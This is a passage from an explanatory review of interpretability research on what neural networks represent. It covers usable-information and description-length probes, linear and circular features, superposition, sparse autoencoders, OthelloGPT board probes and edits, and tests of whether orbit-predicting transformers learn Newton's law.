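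Allowing more powerful readers doesn't give a natural cutoff either. In anyone who can recognise a cat, the rest of the visual system acts as a decoder for the retina. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its contents only for someone with the key. If any reader is allowed, the retina represents cats explicitly, and the distinction between explicit and implicit representation disappears.

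Linear readouts suit artificial networks better, since their units compute weighted sums. But when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. (The hypothesis is that networks represent many properties in linearly readable form.) In one study it describes, a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. Counting information as explicit only if one linear step can read it is a reasonable convention, but a system's own later stages may be able to extract more.

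### Measures that count the reader's limits

Researchers can choose a different kind of reader for each purpose and make that choice part of the measurement. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. A reader with unlimited computation could learn the enemy's plans from the messages, but they are useless to anyone who can't decipher them.

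Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f sees a signal x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Its surprise at the true answer is −log₂ f[x](y), which is 0 if it was certain of that answer and 1 bit if it gave it a probability of one half. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average surprise that readers in V can achieve when they see X,

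I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise without seeing X. If V includes every possible reader, I_V is ordinary mutual information. For the staircase light, it depends on the reader as follows:

| Permitted readers | From a and b | From a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|
| Any reader | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A linear threshold, with one probability on each side | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
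| A probability that changes smoothly with a weighted sum | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The best threshold reader gives "on" a probability of zero when both switches are down and two thirds otherwise. Its average surprise is 0.69 bits, so it gains 0.31 bits of usable information. The smooth reader is logistic regression, a common form of linear probe. Its best prediction from a and b alone is always 50%, but its predictions can get arbitrarily close to certainty when ab is available. Computing ab therefore creates usable information, as the later stages of vision do for a linear reader.

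Usable information measures how well the best permitted reader does, but not how hard that reader is to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that includes this difficulty. Suppose two people both have a network's activations for 1,000 sentences, but only one knows which sentences are questions. The measure is the number of bits she must send to tell the other.

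In one version of the method, she sends the labels one at a time. Before each label, both people train the same probe on all the labels so far and use it to predict the next one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the cost as the sum of the probe's surprises,

L = Σ −log₂ p(yₜ | xₜ, θₜ₋₁),

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's weights after the first t − 1 labels.

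If the labels are half yes and half no, sending them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe trained on one network's activations guesses for the first 50 labels and then predicts perfectly, while a probe trained on another's guesses for the first 600. Sending the labels takes 50 bits with the first probe and 600 with the second, although a standard test would give both 100% once they were trained. Another version of the method instead adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to correct its errors. Voita and Titov found description length more informative and more stable than the results of standard probes.

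Both measures still depend on the choice of readout. A probe learns quickly only if its inductive bias suits how the network lays out the information. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) therefore treats decodability as a joint property of a representation, a set of permitted readouts and a tolerance for error.

### Information, usable and used

Readable information may still have no effect on what a system does. Baker and colleagues organise the different meanings of "representation" into three levels, which they regard as suited to different research projects and not as better or worse:

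| Level | What a representation must do | The staircase computer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Depend statistically on the thing it represents | a and b are enough |
| Usable | Carry information relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or at least one of these | a, b and ab |
| Used | Affect what the system does | a, b and ab, if the computer combines them to run an electricity meter |

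The information level is so permissive that a person's heart rate counts as representing how excited they are. Representations also can't be wrong at this level. If a brain area responds to faces and also to electrical sockets that look like faces, it correctly represents "face or face-like object". We can call the response to a socket an error only if we assume that the area's job is to find faces, which brings in the system's goals.

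At the usable level, information can be relevant without being in a usable format, or the reverse. An object's identity matters to an animal, but at the retina this information is in an unusable format. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read from a rat's brain activity, even though it is irrelevant to finding the way out.

Researchers usually have to intervene on a system to show that it uses a representation. Electrically stimulating the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. These effects are much stronger evidence that the brain uses the area's activity to recognise faces than successfully reading out face information from that activity would be.

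### Why a network may ignore what a probe can read

Suppose the staircase computer has all three units, but its only output is a lamp on a control panel that shows the value of a. A linear probe can read perfectly from the units whether the staircase light is on. But the computer gives b and ab no weight in its output, so flipping the other switch changes the staircase light without changing the panel.

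A trained network can contain information that it does not use, for several reasons. Training usually rewards correct outputs and often does not penalise the network for keeping other details. A property can also be readable because it tends to accompany one that the network uses. If the cows in the training pictures usually stand on grass, a probe may be able to predict grass from activations that the network uses only to recognise a cow's shape. The information may also be in a part of the system that has no connection to the part that would need it.

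*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens in practice. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. A probe's accuracy in reading a property also doesn't necessarily reflect how important the property is to a model's behaviour.

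Interventions can mislead too. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but a bird with permanent damage to that region soon recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs other regions. In neural networks, later components can partly compensate when some of the attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) are switched off, so a small effect doesn't prove that the network made little use of those heads.

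Information that a network ignores may still be useful to an engineer. Baker and colleagues note that adapting a trained network to a new task requires only that the network already has the right information in a usable format, whether or not it originally used that information. In the staircase example, an engineer could make the panel lamp show whether the light is on just by connecting the lamp to the three units with weights of 1, 1 and −2.

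## What do trained networks represent explicitly, and in what form?

An engineer can rewire the staircase computer because its three units have known meanings. A trained network's activations are unlabeled, and even a small network has hundreds in each layer. To find out what they represent, researchers need some idea of the form to look for.

Most of them start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction, or fixed list of numbers, in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as

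h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic. Only the step from features to activations has to be a weighted sum.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

Much of the early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language network learns for each word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the list for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", comes close to the one for "queen". One direction seemed to lead from masculine words to feminine ones. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that, with a set of embeddings called GloVe, this arithmetic solved 75% of the analogies in some tests but under 30% in a larger one.

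The survey separates three claims that researchers make under the same name:

- The strong version is that networks represent all the features they use as directions.
- The weak version is that they represent some of those features as directions.
- The causal version concerns concepts with two opposite values, such as masculine and feminine. It holds that a single direction v captures the difference within every pair of words, measures the concept and can be used to change it.

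If E(x) is the network's list of numbers for x, the causal version says that

E(queen) − E(king) ≈ E(woman) − E(man) ≈ v,

v · E(x) measures how feminine x is, and

E(king) + v ≈ E(queen).

A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak version, because it claims only that some features are linear. The causal version is more precise, but it doesn't cover features without an opposite, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

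The survey therefore proposes testing for one feature at a time and specifying the network, layer and data. A layer represents the feature linearly if some weights W and offset b can predict it from the layer's activations h, as Wh + b, with an average error below an agreed limit. This test does not establish whether the network uses the representation.

### Why training might favour directions

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A unit that computes a weighted sum compares its input with a template, so its activation grows as the match improves. The next layer can read a direction in one step, whereas other forms take more computation. Directions may also help a network generalise to new combinations of features, because adding one feature to the activations leaves the directions of the others unchanged.

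The output of a language model provides another reason. The model gives every possible next word a score, h · u(word), where h is its last layer of activations and u(word) is that word's list of output weights. It then converts the scores into probabilities in such a way that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The difference between the two words' output weights is therefore a direction that measures how much more likely the model is to output "queen" than "king". Any two words have such a direction, even before training, so it doesn't show that "king" and "queen" share a direction with "man" and "woman". Kiho Park and colleagues found in 2024 that several concepts, including gender and the relation between a country and its capital, have shared directions in the last layer of Llama 2.

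The mathematical results concern the last layer, but researchers usually find the clearest directions in the middle of a network. The survey lists the reason for this difference as an open problem. The kind of unit may also matter. In the mathematical analysis in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), networks with one type of smooth unit can end up close to the theoretical prediction for purely linear networks, while networks with ReLU units differ dramatically.

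### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model needs to represent far more than 512 features. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks do this through superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations but five features, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, with the feature's direction as the weights, and counts the feature as present if the result is above 0.4.

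| Features present | Reading for 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.00** | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | **1.31** | **1.31** | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | **0.62** | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The method works when one feature or two neighbouring features are present. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the next layer misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features seldom occur together.

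Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon. Large layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

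These networks are tiny, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. But superposition would explain why single units in real networks often respond to several unrelated things. If it does, researchers have to look for directions to find out what such a network represents, instead of examining one unit at a time.

### Finding directions without labels

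A linear probe finds a direction only for a property that the researcher has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of possible features, using only a few at a time. It computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ) and h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and eᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and offset that detect it. A common training rule minimises

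|h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The list contains more features than h has dimensions, to allow for superposition. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each feature and try to name it.

Early sparse autoencoders found features such as "words beginning with w" in a small language model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, represented as a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. Amplifying it made the model's answers shift towards the bridge.

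The method assumes that the activations are a sum of directions and that few features are present at once. If either assumption is wrong, the sparse autoencoder will still produce a list of features. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 together give the same activations as feature 2 alone at 62% strength. The penalty favours feature 2 alone because it uses less total activation, even if features 1 and 3 are the ones actually present.

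The features also depend on the training run. Hu and colleagues point out that they are not a unique way to divide up a network's activations. Separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features, though each set as a whole may span much the same part of the activations. Sparse autoencoders are therefore a good source of hypotheses about what a network represents, but their features aren't a definitive list of what it represents.

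### A network that learned Othello

The best worked example of searching for explicit representations uses the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

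In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received the moves so far as a list of squares, such as D3, C5, and had to predict a legal next move. It was never given the rules or shown a board. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The network had not just memorised games, because a second network trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

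Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, while probes with an extra layer were up to 98% accurate. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially non-linear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

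| Probe | Accuracy in the worst layer | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The staircase light example shows how this can happen. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and 0 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and 0 if it is White's. The disc is black exactly when m and t match, and no weighted sum can detect a match, as with the two switches. A network can therefore explicitly represent whose disc it is and whose turn it is, while leaving the disc's colour implicit. The non-linear probe succeeded because its extra layer can check whether m and t match.

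*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimated that a linear readout would reach 76% accuracy if it knew where players had placed discs but ignored every change of colour. The black/white probe's 75% therefore gave no evidence that the network keeps track of those changes. The same calculation for "mine" and "yours" gave 80%, far below what the probes achieved.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) argues that "mine" and "yours" are the natural categories for working out legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players. People looking at a board naturally think in terms of black and white, and Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against projecting such preconceptions onto a network.

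Explicitness depends on which variable a researcher asks about. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a unit whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The unit is both a non-linear representation of distance and a linear representation of distance squared. The second description is more informative because the law of gravity uses the square.

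Trained networks' representations may have more structure than separate probes reveal. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) observes that a square and the colour of its disc are distinct concepts, which independent probes do not account for.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both teams then tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They edited the activations to change one square, let the network finish its calculation, and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

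Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe reported the new board. Nanda and colleagues simply added a direction,

h′ = h + αd,

where d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square and α sets the size of the change.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, step by step | 2.68 | 0.12 |
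| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. The unreachable boards are especially convincing because the network can't have memorised moves for them from its training games. Adding one vector also worked as well as the more elaborate method, which suggests that later layers read the board from the "mine" and "yours" directions.

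*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether OthelloGPT holds a second copy of the board. A linear probe on the fifth layer read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers removed that probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three options. This rules out a second linear copy in that layer, but not a non-linear one.

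Nanda and colleagues suggest that, besides using its representation of the board, the network has simpler methods for finding legal moves, which work when few empty squares remain. From about the middle of a game, they often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Even late in the game, though, editing the board representation changed the network's moves, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

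### Circles, spirals and onions

The Othello board turned out to be linear once researchers asked about the right variable. Other features have resisted this treatment.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models such as Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A single line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, while a circle makes them neighbours. An idealised version places day number k at

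(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Moving forward by three days is then a rotation through three sevenths of a circle.

Whether this counts as non-linear is disputed. The survey treats it as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, because no single direction represents the day. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls such features multi-dimensional but linear. Each day in the idealised circle is explicit by the one-step criterion. For example, a weighted sum along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

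It is also disputed whether the points between the days represent intermediate times. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as they would if the circle represented continuous time. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) fitted a curve through the seven days and found that the model's sensitivity to changes along it followed a sevenfold pattern, higher between the days than at them. This fits seven separate states better than a continuous scale. The two findings are compatible if small shifts around a day carry information but the wide gaps between days do not. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not apply to circles that represent other features.

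The survey also lists several language models that represent numbers on a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. A spiral can combine a line, which can represent a number's size, with a circle, which can represent something that repeats, such as the last digit.

Small recurrent networks are a clearer exception. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained some to repeat sequences of symbols and found that they represented each symbol's position in concentric layers, like an onion. Position depended on the size of the activations, not their direction. No linear threshold can separate a complete layer from everything inside it, because two opposite points on the layer average to the centre. If both points score above the threshold, the centre does too.

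According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody had as of 2025 found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of this kind. The strong hypothesis is false for neural networks in general, but whether it holds for large language models depends largely on whether a circular representation counts as linear.

### Frequent relations become linear

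Facts can also differ in form within one model. Suppose a model has activations s for a country and o for its capital. If the relation between them is linear, the same weights W and offset b will give

o ≈ Ws + b

for every country. In 2025 Jack Merullo and colleagues tested relations like this in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They found that a relation tends to be linear if its two members often appear together in the training text, as countries and capitals do. Rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives, tend not to have this form.

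Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both kinds of relation well. A model can therefore correctly name who runs a company without representing the relation in a form that one linear step can use. A researcher who relied on linear methods would underestimate what the model has learned, especially about less common subjects. Merullo and colleagues observed a correlation, so it is still uncertain whether frequency causes the difference.

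### If any mapping is allowed, any algorithm fits

Linear methods can miss some of what a network represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that using more complicated methods and checking the results with interventions isn't enough to solve this problem.

They studied causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their examples uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The test works as follows:

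1. A reversible function, the alignment map, converts a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable.
2. The researchers replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver.
3. They convert the result back into activations and let the network finish.
4. If the network now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would with its variable changed, it passes.

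Training adjusts the alignment map so that the network passes as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces it. A complex enough map can then, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself, because it can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations to produce that answer.

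The problem also occurred in practice. Language models with random weights scored 100% on the test when the maps were non-linear, although they couldn't do the task at all. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score, and scores roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively supports the linear hypothesis but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

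Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss representations like the onion, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever they look for. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its examples, a more flexible kind of linear map made it seem that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

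### What claims about representation need

The claim that a network represents X is incomplete unless it specifies how complicated a mapping the researcher allowed. A result is more informative if the mapping is simple and the same method fails on an untrained network. The mapping should also work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored low on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training. We would expect this if the maps had memorised their examples instead of finding a general variable.

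The Othello evidence is strong by these standards. Each state of each square maps to a single direction, probes do much worse on an untrained copy of the network, and Li and colleagues' edits worked even on boards that can't occur in a real game. The evidence is weaker for most features found in large language models, where researchers have no equivalent of the known board to check their answers against.

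## Does accurate prediction show that a network has learned the underlying structure?

The Othello network developed a readable internal representation of the board while learning to predict moves, but the history of astronomy gives a reason to doubt that accurate prediction generally requires a network to learn what lies behind its data. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well but were no help with anything else. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and also applied to tides and falling apples. Someone who saw only the two men's predictions for the planets could hardly have told their theories apart.

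### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose to tell such cases apart by giving a trained network something new to learn. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner does better on some problems than on others. A network that has learned a particular world model should do best on problems that depend on that model's states. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

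1. The researcher specifies a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the state is the board that results from a list of moves.
2. A program makes up many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state, for example by tossing a coin for each board.
3. A fresh copy of the network trains on each dataset.
4. The researcher compares each copy's predictions for different inputs that it didn't train on.

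The test doesn't score accuracy, because a state that is missing from the dataset has no right answer. Instead, it measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike and inputs in different states differently. If φ(x) is the state of input x and m(x) is a copy's prediction, the two measures are

R = the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′),

D = the probability that m(x) ≠ m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

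For example, suppose a counter starts at the left end of a track with three positions and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RSR both end at position 3. Here is how four learners would score on these sequences, if their predictions for different groups are independent coin tosses:

| What the learner goes by | R | D |
|---|---|---|
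| Position | 100% | 50% |
| Last move | 75% | 25% |
| Nothing (always answers 0) | 100% | 0% |
| A separate coin toss for every sequence | 50% | 50% |

Even a perfect learner gets only 50% on D, because two coin tosses agree half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither measure is enough alone, since a learner that always gives the same answer scores perfectly on R.

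Unlike a linear probe, this test doesn't depend on how the network represents the board. The result is the same whether the network stores an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine", because both descriptions imply the same boards.

### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

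In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on small datasets whose labels were weighted sums of these quantities. Because the labels were continuous, the researchers measured how far apart the predictions were instead of counting matches. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

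The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the sun's pull on a planet,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's predictions implied. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including

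F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

When the researchers gave a simple model the true states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas may exaggerate how much the laws differ. Planets in the simulation had at most a thousandth of our sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is therefore nearly constant, and the search probably found no pattern in that sample. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they followed five other laws.

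Three large language models from 2025 also did poorly in a small version of the test. They received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, in a prompt that didn't mention forces. Newer models may do better.

### The track and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the coin-toss version of the test on networks that had learned to predict legal moves on a five-position track or in Othello. The pretrained networks below chose legal moves at least 99% of the time.

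| Task and network | R (rescaled) | D (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Track, transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Track, pretrained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Track, pretrained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer without pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, pretrained transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, pretrained LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 |

They suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. On the track, for instance, all three middle positions allow the same moves. In Othello, the pretrained transformer's D was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. A network fine-tuned to predict the whole board often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

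These scores need not contradict the earlier evidence that an Othello network uses its representation of the board, since editing that representation changed its moves as predicted. A network can represent the board and still have the order of the moves available, and fine-tuning may draw on either. The coin-toss labels are also an odd test of D, because two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels. A learner that tends to give similar boards similar labels would score lower even if it relied only on the board.

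The pretrained transformer did better on more natural tasks. When the new task was to say which player had more discs, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for a transformer without pretraining. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on their test tended to do better at such tasks. The transformer was an exception, because pretraining improved its accuracy but not its scores. It had learned something useful about the board that the coin-toss test did not detect.

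### Changing the transformer's built-in biases

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the network hadn't learned Newton's law because of the transformer's built-in biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. It learned this only partly, and the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of 0.86, meaning it accounted for 86% of the variation. The force in Newton's law depends on distance, so a network can hardly compute it without measuring distances accurately.

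Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers instead. This let small errors build up when the network predicted from its own predictions, so simulated planets crashed into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With both changes, the network predicted orbits better than one using bins, but it still didn't represent forces precisely.

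The remaining change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. In Newton's theory, two recent positions are enough if the time step Δ is short and the sun's mass M is fixed:

position(t + Δ) ≈ 2 × position(t) − position(t − Δ) + Δ² × acceleration(t).

Without the last term, the planet would simply repeat its last movement. The acceleration is GM/r² towards the sun, so it depends only on where the planet is now. A network that sees 100 positions has an alternative, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes on the two kinds of network gave the following results:

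| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Changing the built-in biases did produce a more physical model. But the network that was given 100 positions made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that fits a curve, as Kepler did, over the one that uses forces, as Newton did.

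Liu and colleagues describe their biases as simple and general. A preference for the recent past does suit many subjects, but the choice of exactly two positions is more specific, since they took it from the form of Newton's law. Their orbits were also simpler than the original ones, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Because they relied on linear probes, they showed that the force could be read from the network, but not that the network would use it when learning something new.

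### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the inductive bias probe because fine-tuning changes the network, so a bad result may reflect damage from the test. They repeated the orbital experiment, tried several ways of reading the force, and checked the results on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
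|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the pretrained network, weights unchanged | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and distance from the sun were harder to read from the activations that had changed most, while its mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues attribute this partly to the fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of solar systems with suns of different masses when they looked for a force law, and they still didn't find Newton's law.

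The pretrained network represents the law only approximately. The linear probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average. Symbolic regression on those predictions found a 1/r² term, but this term was added to a remainder instead of being multiplied by the masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe for the gas's energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2. With full fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71, apparently because the networks learned the task from scratch.

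The two results are compatible because the teams tested different things. A linear probe tests whether the force is usable in the network without changing its weights, and the inductive bias probe tests whether the network builds on the force when all its weights can change. The orbital network seems to pass the first test approximately and fail the second.

### Do better networks come to represent the world alike?

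Many researchers expect such failures to disappear as networks improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared representation of the world. They argued that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work well enough for all of them, and that a bias toward simplicity narrows the choice further.

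Huh and colleagues compared networks by looking at which inputs each one places close together. Suppose a vision network's activations for a photo of a harbour are closest to its activations for photos of a beach and a lake. If a language model's activations for the harbour caption are also closest to those for the beach and lake captions, the two networks match on the harbour. They found that vision networks that did well on more tasks matched each other more closely, and that language models that were better at predicting text matched vision networks more closely.

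The trend is impressive because the language models had learned from text alone, but their agreement with vision models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is a weak match or a strong one obscured by noise. The comparison also gives little information about how a network arrives at its activations. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the networks had found the underlying structure, since networks that all fitted ellipses would also agree with each other.

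### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the expectation that better performance brings better representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. An image generator's representation would be entangled if changing a person's hair colour also changed the leaves in the background. Their ideal is a "unified factored" representation, which handles each concept once and keeps independent concepts separate.

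Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour there. Running it on every point produces the picture. A researcher can draw the activation of any unit in the same way, and so see what every part of the network contributes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the program made random changes to the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Visitors didn't need to aim for a particular picture, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

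Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, units show irregular patchworks, and the left and right sides don't match until the output.

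The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, and changing a single weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. Training networks with ordinary ReLU units, or looking at combinations of units instead of single ones, didn't remove the disorder.

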